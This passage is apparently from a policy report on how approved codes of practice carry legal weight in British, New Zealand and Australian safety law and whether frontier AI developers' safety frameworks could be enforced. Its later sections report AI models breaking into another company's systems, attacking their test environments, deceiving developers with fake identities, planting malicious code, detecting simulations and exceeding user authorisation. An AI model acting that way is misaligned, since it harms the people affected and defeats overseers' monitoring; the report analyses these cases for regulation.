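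The judgment does not mention an approved code. The prosecution had a death, a section 3 charge and section 40, which already gave it most of what section 17 could have. Reported cases are scarce, partly because guilty pleas keep many out of the law reports, and juries do not explain their verdicts, so nobody can say with much confidence how often section 17 changes a result. Codes may have more effect before trial, when a lawyer sees a clear departure from the code and advises the firm to plead guilty, though that is hard to measure.

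### Improvement notices

An inspector can use a code before a trial. Under section 21 of the 1974 Act, an inspector who believes that a firm is breaking the law can serve an improvement notice, which sets a deadline for fixing the breach. If there is a risk of serious personal injury, the inspector can serve a prohibition notice under section 22, and this can stop the work at once.

Section 23 lets the inspector add directions on how to remedy the problem and base them on an approved code. The directions can also offer a choice, so a notice might let the joinery firm either carry out the code's weekly inspections or fit a sensor.

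A notice can require a particular firm to act on a code's general advice by a particular date, and failing to comply with the notice is an offence even though failing to follow the code is not. The firm can appeal to an employment tribunal and argue that monthly inspections were good enough. The tribunal may consider the code, as Robens wanted, but section 17's rule on proof does not apply because the appeal is not a criminal proceeding.

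An AI regulator with similar powers could require a developer to repeat an overdue test while there was still time to act on the result. This might well prevent more harm than the threat of prosecution, particularly for dangers so severe that a fine afterwards would do little good.

### Civil claims

Section 17 has no equivalent rule on proof for civil claims, but judges can still consider a code. The main authority is *Ellis v Bristol City Council* (2007). The claimant, who worked in a care home for people with dementia, slipped in a pool of urine in a corridor. Marshall, a solicitor writing in the Law Society Gazette, reports that the smooth vinyl floor was slippery when wet and that there had been many falls. The regulations required a floor suitable for its purpose, and L24, the workplace code, gave advice on how to provide one.

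The trial judge refused to consider the code and dismissed the claim. The Court of Appeal allowed the claimant's appeal. According to Litigation Letter's *Unsafe place of work*, the court's view was that the judge should have considered the code when deciding whether the workplace was unsafe. Lady Justice Smith held that a code designed to explain regulations gives some help in interpreting them. But she told judges to treat such guidance with caution, because it "may be wrong" and lacks the authority of a court decision.

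The Court of Appeal in *Broadfield v Meyrick Estate Management* (2011) went further in relying on L24. Mrs Broadfield fell at the top of a steep cottage staircase, where two steps had no handrail. The regulations required "suitable and sufficient" handrails, and the trial judge thought the rail lower down was enough. The appeal judges read the regulation together with the code, which called for a handrail on at least one side of every staircase, and concluded that the employer should have provided one beside the top steps. Mrs Broadfield still lost, because the trial judge had found that she could not have used a rail there as she fell.

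Courts can also treat guidance without approved status as evidence. *Kennedy v Cordia (Services) LLP* (2016) concerned a home carer in Glasgow who slipped on an icy path in December 2010 on her way to a client. Her employer, Cordia, knew that such accidents had averaged about four a year since 2005, and there were 16 in 2010. An expert witness, a former factory inspector, presented HSE guidance, research on anti-slip footwear and examples of employers who supplied it. The Scottish appeal judges held that he should not have given much of this evidence. The UK Supreme Court disagreed and restored the finding that Cordia was liable.

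Cordia had relied on a risk assessment that used a scale from a British Standard. The assessment rated the risk "tolerable" because harm was supposedly highly unlikely, but Cordia's own safety manager accepted that it was "a dead cert" that somebody would fall. The expert thought the same scale should have produced a rating of "substantial". The case shows that a court will check whether an employer applied a standard sensibly, which is relevant to any AI code that relies on developers' own ratings of their models. It does not show that an employer can follow a standard properly and still be liable.

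All three accidents happened when an employee could sue directly for a breach of most health and safety regulations. The Enterprise and Regulatory Reform Act 2013 removed that right, with limited exceptions, for later breaches. A claimant now usually has to prove negligence, meaning that the employer failed to take reasonable care and this caused the injury. In a case like *Broadfield*, a claimant would no longer succeed just by showing that the regulations required a handrail.

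*Kennedy* illustrates the difference. The Supreme Court agreed that Cordia had been negligent, but thought it difficult to support an award of damages on that ground, because the trial judge had made no proper finding that the negligence caused Miss Kennedy's fall. She won under the regulations instead. They required equipment that would adequately control the risk, so the court could infer that the missing equipment would probably have helped.

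Codes have remained useful to claimants since 2013. In *Kennedy*, the court treated the statutory duty to assess risks as part of the background for deciding what a reasonable employer would have done. An approved code can help in the same way, but the claimant has to persuade the judge that the employer was careless to depart from it.

The change would make little difference to a general duty on AI developers modelled on section 3. Section 47 of the 1974 Act has never allowed people to sue for a breach of the general duties. If Parliament copied that restriction, someone harmed by a model would have to bring an ordinary negligence claim and use the code as evidence.

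### Does following the code protect a defendant?

Section 17 does not give legal force to HSE's assurance that following an approved code is enough. It covers only firms that fail to observe a code, and Parliament did not add a safe harbour for firms that do observe one.

In practice the assurance gives firms strong protection. HSE would be reluctant to prosecute a firm for doing what HSE had said was enough. If it did, the firm could show the jury the assurance, and might also ask the judge to stop the case as an abuse of process. Where section 40 applies, the code would be excellent evidence that nothing more was reasonably practicable.

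However, the firm would still have to prove that point, and the code might not cover the whole charge. The joinery firm could inspect its guard every week and still commit an offence by failing to train its operators. HSE's view of what is "enough" also would not necessarily bind other prosecutors, such as the Crown Prosecution Service, which brought the nursing home case, and it would not bind the court. Lady Justice Smith's warning that a code may be wrong came in a civil case, but criminal courts also have the final say on what the law requires.

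Following an approved code is therefore best seen as strong evidence of compliance, not as a complete defence. That evidence is weakest when the firm knows something the code does not cover, a problem that also arose with an old noise code in *Baker v Quantum Clothing* (2011). Suppose an AI code called for tests every six months, and a developer's staff discovered a dangerous ability two months after the last round. The developer could follow the code and wait for the next scheduled test, but it would find it very hard to persuade a jury that acting sooner was not reasonably practicable.

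## How have other laws changed the legal weight of a code?

Section 17 of the 1974 Act is strict with firms that depart from an approved code but gives no formal protection to firms that follow one. Other laws treat these groups differently than section 17 does, and Parliament could borrow from any of them if it created a duty for frontier AI developers.

| Type of rule | If a firm follows the code | If a firm departs from the code |
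|---|---|---|
| Evidence only (New Zealand's 2015 Act before its amendment) | The firm can use the code as evidence that it complied | The prosecution can use the code as evidence that it did not |
| Must take into account (UK telecoms security code) | Courts and the regulator must consider the code, which counts in the firm's favour | Courts and the regulator must consider the code, which counts against the firm |
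| Reverse burden (*Health and Safety at Work etc. Act 1974*) | The firm has strong evidence of compliance but no guarantee | In a criminal trial, the firm must prove that it complied another way |
| Comply or match (Queensland) | The firm has done what the rule requires | The firm breaks the rule unless its own method is at least as safe |
| Safe harbour (New Zealand's 2026 amendment, Online Safety Act 2023) | The law treats the firm as having complied | The firm loses this protection and must meet the duty another way |

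These rules cannot be ranked simply from weak to strong, because the 1974 Act is harsher than New Zealand's new law on firms that depart from a code but does less for firms that comply. Parliament could combine two of the rules, for example by giving a safe harbour to developers that follow a code and putting the burden of proof on those that do not.

### Codes as evidence

New Zealand's Health and Safety at Work Act 2015 is closely related to the 1974 Act. It drew on the Robens system and on Australia's model safety legislation, according to the *Regulatory Impact Statement* (2025) from the Ministry of Business, Innovation and Employment (MBIE). Before the amendment, an approved code was only evidence of whether a business had complied.

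If the joinery firm that inspected its guard monthly had been in New Zealand, the prosecution could have cited the code's weekly inspections as evidence of what the firm should have done. The firm could have responded with evidence about its sensor, but departing from the code would not in itself have required it to prove anything. Ireland's *Safety, Health and Welfare at Work Act 2005* also makes relevant codes admissible in criminal trials.

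According to the explanatory note to the *Health and Safety at Work Amendment Bill*, New Zealand's regulators had developed relatively few of these codes since the 2015 Act came into force, and most of those in use came from the previous Act of 1992. Businesses told MBIE that some codes were out of date and that producing a new one was slow and arduous. MBIE expected industry to put more effort into drafting codes once they could protect the firms that followed them.

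The UK's telecoms security code has slightly more force, because courts and the regulator must take it into account. A judge could not refuse to consider it, as the trial judge did with the workplace code in *Ellis v Bristol City Council*. A similar rule for frontier AI would require courts to consider a code. It would do little to help a prosecutor who could not prove how dangerous an untested model was, because a court can take a code into account and still find that the prosecution has not proved its case.

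### Queensland's "comply or match" rule

Section 26A of Queensland's work health and safety law requires a business to follow an approved code or match its standard of safety in another way. New South Wales appears to have adopted an equivalent that starts in July 2026.

A comply-or-match rule is stricter than section 17. In Britain, the joinery firm could admit that monthly inspections were less safe than weekly ones and still win, if it proved that inspecting more often was not reasonably practicable. Under a comply-or-match rule, the court would compare the firm's method with the code, and the firm would win if its sensor protected workers as well as weekly inspections did. If the sensor was less effective, the cost of weekly inspections would presumably not be a defence. The code therefore works much like a regulation that sets a minimum standard and lets firms choose how to meet it.

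Comply-or-match depends on being able to compare the method in the code with the one used instead. This is fairly easy for a machine guard, since an engineer can estimate how long the blade would be exposed under each method, but it would be much harder for AI. Suppose a code called for a trial in which novices tried to plan a biological attack with the model's help, and a developer ran an automated test instead. Experts might disagree about whether the automated test was as good, and then no one could say confidently whether the developer was breaking the law. Drafters could reduce the problem by stating what each test has to detect, so that a court could judge the alternative against that aim. I still expect comply-or-match to suit security measures and incident reporting better than it suits tests for dangerous abilities.

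### New Zealand's safe harbour

New Zealand's parliament passed the amendment on 1 July 2026, and it received royal assent later that month. Under the Bill as introduced, anyone who acted in accordance with a relevant approved code "must be taken to have complied" with the law on the risk in question. WorkSafe New Zealand's *Changes to the health and safety law* (2026) explains that the regulator therefore cannot take enforcement action on that matter. HSE's assurance to British firms does not have this legal effect. Businesses in New Zealand can still comply with the law without following a code.

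WorkSafe New Zealand gives the start date as 1 April 2027. The law firm Simpson Grierson says the safe harbour applied from 10 July 2026, roughly as the select committee had recommended. A business would be wise to rely on the later date.

The protection covers codes approved from the start date, plus two recent ones on port cargo (2024) and forestry (2025). Older codes count only as evidence until the minister reapproves them, because most of their drafters did not have a safe harbour in mind. The same caution would apply to AI developers' safety frameworks, because a sentence that adequately states a company's intentions might be far too loose to serve as a complete answer to a prosecution.

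The amendment also lets anyone draft a code, including unions, employer organisations and industry bodies. The drafter submits it to the regulator, which must review it and ensure that consultation has taken place. The regulator can then recommend it to the minister, who decides whether to approve it. The New Zealand regulator can amend an outside draft before recommending it, whereas HSE cannot rewrite another body's code.

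According to Site Safe's *Summary of the Health and Safety at Work Amendment Bill Select Committee*, the committee recommended that the regulator check a draft for technical accuracy, consistency with the relevant duty and compatibility with other laws, and consider only those matters when amending it. Checking for consistency with the duty should let the regulator strengthen a draft that requires too little of businesses. It is less clear that the regulator could add a useful precaution to a draft that already met the legal minimum.

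The amendment creates a second kind of safe harbour, for businesses that comply with another law covering the same risk. A boat operator that follows the maritime rule on petrol engines, for instance, will not have to do more about dangerous fumes under the general safety duty. The committee worried that a loosely worded safe harbour would include laws that do not really manage the risk, so it recommended limiting it to requirements that have the effect of managing health and safety risks in the same situation. A British AI law would need a similar limit if it gave credit for compliance with other laws. Otherwise a developer might argue that obeying data protection law was enough to deal with a model's security risks.

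### The government's reasoning

MBIE's 2024 consultation drew more than 500 submissions, and over 600 people gave feedback at roadshows. The main complaint was that businesses did not know what "reasonably practicable" required. As a result, some did too little, while others spent money on paperwork and minor risks. Between 71% and 78% of submitters used codes or guidance, but only 8% agreed that these were working well.

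MBIE thought that writing more and better codes was unlikely to change behaviour much, because businesses would still fear that they had not done enough. A safe harbour would remove that fear. New Zealand Government's *Major overhaul to health and safety laws passes final reading* (2026) quotes the minister, Brooke van Velden, making much the same case to the public.

MBIE's scoring gives this argument only modest support. MBIE compared the options with the existing system on certainty, cost, flexibility, proportionality and safety. Writing more codes under the existing law got one plus on each criterion. Combining the safe harbour with industry drafting got one plus on four criteria but no plus on proportionality, partly because codes might suit large firms better than small ones. The two options scored the same overall, and MBIE recommended doing both and updating regulations. It acknowledged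 that a safe harbour might discourage innovation and that outdated codes were a short-term risk.

The officials who reviewed the statement said it only partially met their quality requirements. They found the case for better guidance compelling, but thought MBIE had done less to show that the 2015 reforms caused excessive compliance costs or that better guidance would fix them. MBIE said it did not have time to consider other options, such as the different ways Australian states treat codes.

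New Zealand's reasoning applies only partly to frontier AI. It was trying to reassure many small businesses that had no safety specialists and were afraid of the regulator. A frontier developer can afford specialists and lawyers. The public would probably not mind if uncertainty led it to run a few unnecessary tests for biological weapons risks. Developers would still benefit from more certainty, but a good code would give them some even without a safe harbour.

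### Objections to the safe harbour

Mitchell (2026), in *How New Zealand's workplace safety law changed*, reports that WorkSafe, the regulator, was concerned that a business might follow an approved process and still have an unsafe situation that the code didn't cover.

The amendment protects a business only on the risks and circumstances that the code covers. How far that protection extends depends on how broadly a court describes the risk. Suppose an AI code told developers how to test whether a model's written advice could help someone make a biological weapon, and a new model could also operate laboratory robots. A developer that had tested only the written advice would also be protected on the risk from the robots if the court decided that the code covered "biological misuse", but not if it decided that the code covered "written advice to novices".

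Under a safe harbour, a developer that found a dangerous ability between scheduled tests could argue that the law treated it as compliant because it had kept to the schedule. Drafters could prevent this by writing a code that requires developers to act promptly on any sign of danger. But they would have to anticipate the problem, whereas a British court can take account of what the drafters missed.

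The tertiary education union, TEU (2026), opposed the whole Bill and argued that several of its changes, including those on codes, would weaken the law's preventative approach. The builders' association, Master Builders, supported the Bill's aims, and its industry wanted more codes and hoped to help write them. Even so, *RMBA Submission on Health and Safety at Work Amendment Bill* asked that codes support higher standards where reasonably practicable and be "not a ceiling".

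Most of the prominent criticism, however, was about other parts of the reform, so the strength of opposition to the Act is not a good measure of opposition to safe harbours. Mike Cosman of the New Zealand Institute of Safety Management objected that the new focus on "critical risks" could leave out back injuries, psychological harm and violence. Engineering New Zealand, the engineers' professional body, welcomed the stronger review of draft codes but objected mainly that small firms would have narrower duties than large ones. The Labour and Green dissent in the committee also focused on small businesses, psychosocial risks and overlapping laws.

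### Whether the reform will last

Labour promised to repeal the Act if it won the general election in November 2026, but it is unlikely to get the chance soon. In *The final 2026 election results are in, but who actually won?*, MacManus (2026) reports that the governing coalition of National, Act and New Zealand First won 65 of the 130 seats, one short of a majority. Labour and its allies won 58 and the Opportunity party won seven, so Labour could not form a government even with Opportunity's support. The coalition needed that support to stay in power.

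Amendments are more likely than repeal. New Zealand First backed the Bill with reservations and pushed the main start date back to April 2027, which left time after the election to negotiate changes. Simpson Grierson reports that the party wants to revisit aspects of the Act whoever wins, and the coalition cannot easily govern without the party's 12 seats. The safe harbour may well survive, because most of the controversy was about other provisions, but businesses and unions could reasonably wait for a government to form before they put much work into drafting codes.

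### The Online Safety Act

Britain already has a safe harbour in digital regulation. Under the Online Safety Act 2023, an online service that adopts the measures recommended in codes by Ofcom, the communications regulator, counts as complying with the duties those measures address. Critics say this discourages companies from doing more.

The complaint is plausible, and the New Zealand builders had the same worry about ceilings. Once a company has adopted every recommended measure, further precautions cost money and bring no extra legal protection. Some companies will take them anyway to protect their users or their reputation, but they have no legal reason to.

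The incentive could be worse for an AI developer, because an extra test may produce unwelcome results. If the developer already has a complete defence, the test can only create work or embarrassment. Under sections 17 and 40, the test could help the developer prove that it did everything reasonably practicable, so the developer has at least some legal reason to run it.

A safe harbour also makes slow revision more harmful. A British court can give less weight to a code that is out of date, but a safe harbour protects everyone who follows the old text until someone revises it. A regulator could limit this harm by giving each approval an expiry date, or by confining the safe harbour to well-understood matters such as incident reporting. Some American proposals would offer AI developers a safe harbour, and they have the same problem.

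### Does more legal weight make people safer?

There is very little evidence on whether changing a code's legal status affects safety. New Zealand's Ministry of Business, Innovation and Employment expected the country's reforms to reduce injuries, but it rated the certainty of its evidence on the benefits as low. It cited no study that separated the effect of a code's legal status from the effect of its contents.

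The national figures cannot show whether giving codes more legal weight improves safety. Work-related deaths in New Zealand fell from 105 in 2016 to 81 in 2022, and injury claims fell from 105 to 88 per 1,000 employees. Codes were only evidence throughout that period, so safety can improve without codes having more weight. Britain, which has a reverse burden, has a much lower rate of work-related deaths than New Zealand. But MBIE did not have time to account for differences in industry structure or in the regulations and guidance available, and a country with more forestry and farming would probably have more deaths under any legal rule.

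Australia is a better comparison because states with similar safety laws give codes different legal effects. A researcher could compare injury rates in Queensland before and after section 26A with those in a state that kept its codes as evidence only. New Zealand will be another test from 2027, when ports and forestry have a safe harbour and most other industries do not. The port and forestry codes are also new, though, so it will be hard to tell whether any improvement came from better advice or from the legal protection. MBIE suggested an initial evaluation of outcomes after about three years.

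Injury rates would not help much in judging a frontier AI code, because the disasters it is meant to prevent would be rare or unprecedented. A regulator would instead have to look at what developers did, such as whether they ran more of the recommended tests, whether they kept running tests the code did not mention, and how quickly they acted on bad results. It could start collecting those figures before the code took effect to establish a baseline.

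## Are developers' safety frameworks written so that a court could apply them?

A court could apply the parts of current frameworks that promise a procedure, such as publishing a report every few months. It would struggle to apply the more important parts, which cover how dangerous a model is and whether its safeguards are good enough, because the developer usually decides both for itself. A regulator that wanted to turn these documents into an approved code would have to rewrite much of them.

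### What the frameworks contain

Version 3.4 of Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026) took effect on 8 July. OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* (2025) dates from April 2025, but OpenAI announced in August 2026 that it was rewriting it, according to Axios' *OpenAI to rewrite its safety rules post-Hugging Face* (2026). *Strengthening our Frontier Safety Framework* (Flynn, King and Dragan, 2025) announced a third version of Google DeepMind's framework, which covers more kinds of risk and refines how the company assesses them.

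Anthropic and OpenAI both set thresholds for biological and chemical weapons and for AI that automates AI research. OpenAI also has thresholds for cyberattacks, which Anthropic does not, but Anthropic has one for AI systems that could sabotage the organisations relying on them, for instance by tampering with how a company trains successor models.

OpenAI sets two levels for each risk. A model that reaches "High" needs adequate safeguards before release, and one that reaches "Critical" also needs them during development. Anthropic separates what it will do itself from what it thinks the whole industry should do. For example, Anthropic recommends that once AI can automate AI research, every developer make a strong argument that even a team backed by a leading state could not cause a catastrophe by using or stealing the model. It does not promise to meet that standard alone. Its own commitments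 at that point include ambitious security research, central logs of all critical development work and an outside review of its risk assessment.

Each company makes the final decisions itself. At Anthropic, the chief executive and the Responsible Scaling Officer decide whether a risk assessment is adequate. The board and the Long-Term Benefit Trust, a separate body that helps oversee the company, must also approve it if the case for going ahead depends heavily on rivals' models posing similar risks. At OpenAI, an internal Safety Advisory Group makes recommendations, the company's leaders accept or reject them, and a board committee oversees their decisions.

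Neither Anthropic nor OpenAI seems to have written its main safety framework for a court. Anthropic uses "catastrophic risk" in its plain meaning, not a statutory one, and has separate documents for legal requirements that go beyond the framework. OpenAI has a separate *Frontier Governance Framework* organised around "systemic risk", the term used in EU law. The definition of severe harm in OpenAI's main framework would still suit a court better than Anthropic's, because it gives rough figures of thousands of people dead or gravely injured, or hundreds of billions of dollars in economic damage.

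### Four provisions in the hands of a prosecutor

A prosecutor must prove a departure from the code before section 17 shifts the burden, so the code's wording has to describe something a developer plainly did or did not do. The table applies this test to four provisions as currently worded.

| Provision | Is there a definite act? | Could an outsider check it? | Who judges the result? | Can the developer waive it? |
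|---|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic: publish a Risk Report every three to six months | Yes | Yes | Anthropic, in most cases | Yes, by amending the policy |
| Anthropic: obtain outside review of certain Risk Reports | Yes, if two conditions apply | Only in part | Anthropic decides whether the conditions apply; the reviewer judges the report | Yes, by amending the policy |
| OpenAI: halt development of a Critical model until it has specified adequate safeguards | Unclear | Hardly at all | OpenAI | Leadership has the final say |
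| OpenAI: release a High model only after sufficiently minimising the risk | Yes, the release | The release, but not most of the evidence | OpenAI | Leadership has the final say |

The duty to publish Risk Reports comes closest to something a court could apply. A prosecutor could prove that seven months had passed without one. Anthropic also lists what each report must contain, including the threats it considered, the test results, the safeguards in place and the remaining risk. A prosecutor could easily prove that a section was missing, but proving that a section was misleading would be much harder.

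Anthropic's policy requires outside review only when a report covers a "highly capable" model and has significant redactions, though the trust can ask for a review in other cases. The redaction condition is promising because it depends on what "a reasonable external safety researcher" would consider important, and courts are used to deciding what a reasonable person would think. But the policy leaves that judgement to Anthropic's officers, its board and the trust.

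The other condition would be harder for a court to apply. A model is highly capable if Anthropic concludes that it has crossed the threshold for automated research. One way to cross it is for the pace of AI progress to double, probably because of that automation. In Anthropic's example, computing power and algorithmic efficiency each triple in a normal year, so the effective scale of training grows ninefold. Doubling the pace would fit two years' growth into one, making the scale 81 times larger (9 × 9). A prosecutor would have to estimate the growth in both computing power and efficiency from the company's private data, then show that automation plausibly caused much of the increase. Anthropic revised this threshold in April and again in July, and acknowledges that it "has proven difficult to operationalize".

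OpenAI's rule on Critical models sounds like the strictest of the four, and it has already come up in practice. On 1 September 2026, OpenAI announced in *Path to Astra* that Astra was its first model to meet the Critical threshold for cyberattacks. The company had already paused certain training for two weeks after another unreleased model broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. It then continued smaller-scale work under stricter controls and restarted a large training run on 28 August. OpenAI released GPT-6 Astra on 3 September, according to its *Safety overview* (2026).

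To show that OpenAI failed to halt development, a prosecutor would first have to establish when the duty to halt began. If it began in August, when OpenAI thought that Astra might be Critical, the continued training could look like a breach, unless OpenAI had by then specified the safeguards it needed. If it began with the formal finding on 1 September, there was no period in which OpenAI had to halt, because it announced the same day that its safeguards were good enough. OpenAI may well have behaved responsibly throughout. But it decided for itself when the model became Critical, what counted as an adequate safeguard and when it had one, so a jury could hardly be sure that it had broken the rule.

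The release rule has a similar weakness. OpenAI reported that Astra refused 91.5% of requests in tests of attempts to trick it into helping with cyberattacks, compared with 59% for its predecessor. But OpenAI published no pass mark, and it relies on other safeguards to catch requests that the model does not refuse. An expert witness could therefore say that Astra was safer than its predecessor, but not whether it was safe enough to release.

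A developer could not waive these provisions if they were copied into an approved code, because it cannot change the approved text. At present, Anthropic's board can amend the policy after consulting the trust, and the company need not publish the new version until the day it takes effect. Drafters would still have to replace phrases such as "if we conclude" with factual conditions that a court could decide from the evidence.

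### GPT-6.1 Astra

On 28 September 2026, OpenAI confirmed that it would not release GPT-6.1 Astra, a model it had planned to launch in October. *OpenAI Shelves Newest AI Model After It 'Didn't Quite Meet the Bar'* (Ray, 2026) reports that Saachi Jain, OpenAI's head of safety systems, said the company held the model back because it showed high levels of deception and was willing to go beyond what users had asked without checking with them. According to *'More Deceptive Than Predecessor'* (Kanchwala, 2026), the model did worse than its predecessor on two evaluations, one of staying within authorised limits and one of reporting its own actions.

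OpenAI's cancellation of the Astra 6.1 launch is good evidence that a developer will sometimes apply its own standard even when it stands to lose business. Jackson (2026), in *Scrapping Astra 6.1 looks like a good call*, notes that the decision came just before OpenAI's annual developer event and that some users promised to switch to Anthropic. He thinks OpenAI made the right decision but argues that no private company should be the one to make it.

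The case is less informative about whether a court could have enforced the standard. OpenAI's framework treats deception as a research category, without the High and Critical thresholds that it sets for cyberattacks. For any model with High or Critical capabilities, the framework requires a report on safeguards against misalignment (a model acting against its developer's intentions), but OpenAI's leadership decides whether those safeguards are enough. If OpenAI had released GPT-6.1 Astra anyway, a prosecutor relying on the framework would probably have struggled to name a rule that the company had broken.

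Outsiders could see that the launch did not happen, and they had Jain's explanation, but they could not test the unreleased model to check whether that explanation was complete. Jackson points out that they also could not confirm that OpenAI would fix the problems before reusing the same base model, as it plans to do.

Outsiders could test the earlier GPT-6 Astra, and their results were less reassuring than OpenAI's. On 1 September, OpenAI called Astra its "most aligned model to date". When OpenAI gave models very hard hacking tasks, the previous model attacked the surrounding security systems instead of solving the problem in 56% of tests, while Astra never did. Four weeks later, according to Jackson, the AI Security Institute (AISI) reported that in its simulations Astra carried out unsanctioned attacks at a higher rate than earlier OpenAI models. For example, it used fake identities to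 deceive software developers and delivered malicious code to open-source projects.

Both sets of results can be right, because the tests were different. AISI also found that the model often seemed to detect that it was in a simulation, although it attacked some targets that it had described as real. If a code had required developers to show that a new model behaved better than the last one, OpenAI could have cited its own tests and a prosecutor could have cited AISI's. A code would therefore have to specify which behaviour the tests should cover, or who should run them.

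OpenAI has since moved a little towards outside checking. *Our first phase of embedded assessments* describes a pilot, begun in November 2026, in which Apollo Research, METR, Transluce and Goodfire work inside the company to assess its models' alignment, its safeguards and its monitoring. These assessors could serve as independent witnesses for a future prosecutor. The pilot is voluntary, so a code that relied on such assessments would have to require them.

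### How the frameworks scored

The most detailed assessment of the frameworks is *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (Stelling, Murray and colleagues, 2025), from the research organisation SaferAI. It scored twelve developers in December 2025 on 65 weighted criteria, adapted from risk management in industries such as nuclear power, aviation and finance. The criteria cover identifying risks, analysing them, treating them and governing the process. Each score comes with quotations from the developer's framework, the reasoning behind the score and a suggested improvement.

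Scores ranged from 8% for Cohere to 34% for Anthropic, with a median of 18%. Most developers scored close to zero on looking for unidentified risks, and all of them scored below 25% on defining how much risk they would accept. They tended to use words such as "severe" or "acceptable" without saying how to measure them. Safeguards against losing control of an AI system were also weak, because most companies described research they hoped to do.

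These scores measure companies' written commitments, not their conduct, and another team might have scored the same words differently. They also predate Anthropic's rewrite of its policy in February 2026. The criteria were not designed to test whether a court could enforce a framework, so a short document with a few very clear duties might score badly and still be useful to a prosecutor. But the findings on wording are directly relevant to enforcement. Most developers used phrases such as "may consider" or "as appropriate" for major steps like pausing development, which would make a breach very hard to prove, and it was often unclear who had the final say.

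Stelling and colleagues also calculated that a company would score 54%, three times the median, if it adopted the best existing commitment on every criterion. This is roughly what a regulator would get by assembling a code from the strongest parts of existing frameworks. The code would score higher than any company's own framework but would still miss almost half of the available marks. It would be much stronger on governance (75%) than on analysing and evaluating risk (39%). A regulator could therefore copy much of what it needed on decision-making and oversight, but would have to do more of its own work on how much risk is acceptable.

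### What a common code could borrow

Most frameworks include tests, thresholds, safeguards and named decision-makers, and a code could require each of these. The details can differ widely, as a comparison of Anthropic's and OpenAI's frameworks shows.

| Subject | Anthropic | OpenAI |
|---|---|---|
| Help with known biological or chemical weapons | Significant help to people with basic technical training | Meaningful help to people with basic technical training, compared with the tools available in 2021 |
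| Cyberattacks | No threshold | High and Critical thresholds |
| Automated AI research, if measured by speed | Progress doubles | Progress is five times as fast as in 2024, for several months |
| Response at the top research threshold | More security, monitoring and outside review | Halt development until it has specified adequate safeguards |

Developers' thresholds for biological and chemical weapons are similar enough that a regulator could write a common version without much difficulty. Their thresholds for automated research differ more. If AI tripled the pace of progress, Anthropic would probably treat its threshold as crossed, while OpenAI would be well short of its Critical measure of speed. A regulator would have to choose between them or set its own figure, with little evidence on which is right.

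Some of the companies' commitments also depend on what their rivals do. OpenAI may adjust its requirements if another developer releases a high-risk system without comparable safeguards, according to AI News' *OpenAI Updates Safety Framework, Signals Flexibility Amid AI Race*. Anthropic went further in its February rewrite and dropped its commitment to pause development and deployment if it could not put adequate safeguards in place before its models reached the next level, as GovAI's *Anthropic’s RSP v3.0* explains. It now argues that if one careful developer stopped while others carried on, the least careful would set the pace. It still promises to delay in some situations, for example if it has a clear lead over its competitors.

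An approved code should probably leave these allowances out. The general duty concerns the risks that a firm's own business creates, so a joinery firm cannot justify an exposed blade by pointing to one in the workshop next door. Stelling and colleagues also warn that measuring risk against competitors could let standards slip across the industry. A common code would weaken Anthropic's reason for dropping its commitment to pause, at least among the developers that the British duty reached, because they would all face the same rule. Anthropic thinks the best arrangement is probably for third parties to oversee all the relevant developers and decide whether their safety arguments are adequate.

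The most useful measures to borrow might be specific ones that a company already uses. After the Hugging Face breach, OpenAI introduced monitoring that checks every token (a word or part of a word) that a model processes and aims to raise an alarm within 30 minutes of any worrying activity. Constantin (2026), in *OpenAI is rewriting its safety rules after the Hugging Face breach*, reports that the monitoring adds about 20% to the computing required and that OpenAI now makes it compulsory for reinforcement learning on its most capable models. A court could find out fairly easily whether a developer had such a system switched on. The 20% figure would also help, because a developer that said monitoring was not reasonably practicable would have to explain why that much extra computing was grossly disproportionate to the risk.

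### Safety cases as an alternative

Instead of listing measures like this one, a code could require a safety case, which is a structured argument, supported by evidence, that a system poses an acceptable risk. For frontier AI, Stelling and colleagues describe three usual arguments: that the model lacks the dangerous ability, that safeguards would prevent harm even if it has the ability, or that it is unlikely to attempt anything harmful. The first is the simplest, but developers are becoming unable to make it. OpenAI could no longer argue that Astra was incapable of serious cyberattacks, so it had to rely on safeguards and the model's behaviour, which are harder to demonstrate.

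Earlier versions of Anthropic's safety policy listed the controls that future models would need, but the company found such lists "overly rigid" and now prefers to set out what a developer should be able to argue. Its first policy also called for comprehensive tests every three months. Anthropic relaxed that schedule in 2024 because staff were prioritizing frequent tests over better ones.

A safety case would fit well with the general duty. Before releasing a model, the developer would have to explain in writing why its precautions were enough for that model, including against any danger that the code's drafters had not foreseen. If something went wrong, a court could compare what the developer had claimed with what its staff knew at the time, and the developer could not invent a better justification for the trial.

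A bad safety case is harder to prosecute than a missing test, because the developer's own records would reveal the missing test. If the code called only for "a strong argument", the developer could produce a long document and say it had followed the code. The prosecution would then have to prove that the argument was weak, which is the kind of dispute between experts that a code should reduce. Anthropic recognises this problem, noting that developers may have very different views of good risk assessment.

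A safety case can also repeat the developer's mistakes. According to Constantin, OpenAI was not monitoring the model that broke into Hugging Face because the company had underestimated what the model could do. A safety case written by the same people would probably have contained the same error. It might still have helped if it had stated the assumption openly and a knowledgeable outsider had read it in time.

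The best form for a code is therefore probably a safety case with compulsory contents. The code could require the developer to name the threats it considered, report every relevant test result, including bad ones, state its main assumptions, and say what evidence would show that the model was too dangerous to release. It could also require comments from a reviewer with no financial interest in the company, a condition Anthropic already sets for its outside reviewers. A prosecutor could then prove that a developer had left out a bad result or released a model without a review, without having to persuade a jury that the safety case as a whole was poor. A few measures that are easy to check and already in use, such as monitoring during training, could stay in the code as specific requirements.

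## How much legal weight does the EU's code of practice for general-purpose AI carry?

The European Union's General-Purpose AI Code of Practice (the EU Code) already requires something close to a safety case with compulsory contents. Following the EU Code is a recognised way for developers to demonstrate compliance with the AI Act, the EU's main law on artificial intelligence. It does not create a "presumption of conformity" with the Act, although many commentators say it does. Much of the EU Code's force comes from how the regulator treats companies that sign it and companies that refuse.

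### The duties behind the Code

The AI Act applies to "providers", meaning companies that put a model on the EU market, wherever they are based. Under Article 53, providers of general-purpose models must document their models for regulators and businesses that build on them. They must also have a policy on complying with copyright law and publish a summary of the content they used for training.

Article 55 adds duties for providers of the most advanced models, which can create what the Act calls systemic risk, roughly large-scale harm to public health, security or society. These providers must evaluate their models, assess and reduce the risks, report serious incidents and ensure "an adequate level of cybersecurity protection". Like the general duties in the 1974 Act, these duties leave most of the method to the company.

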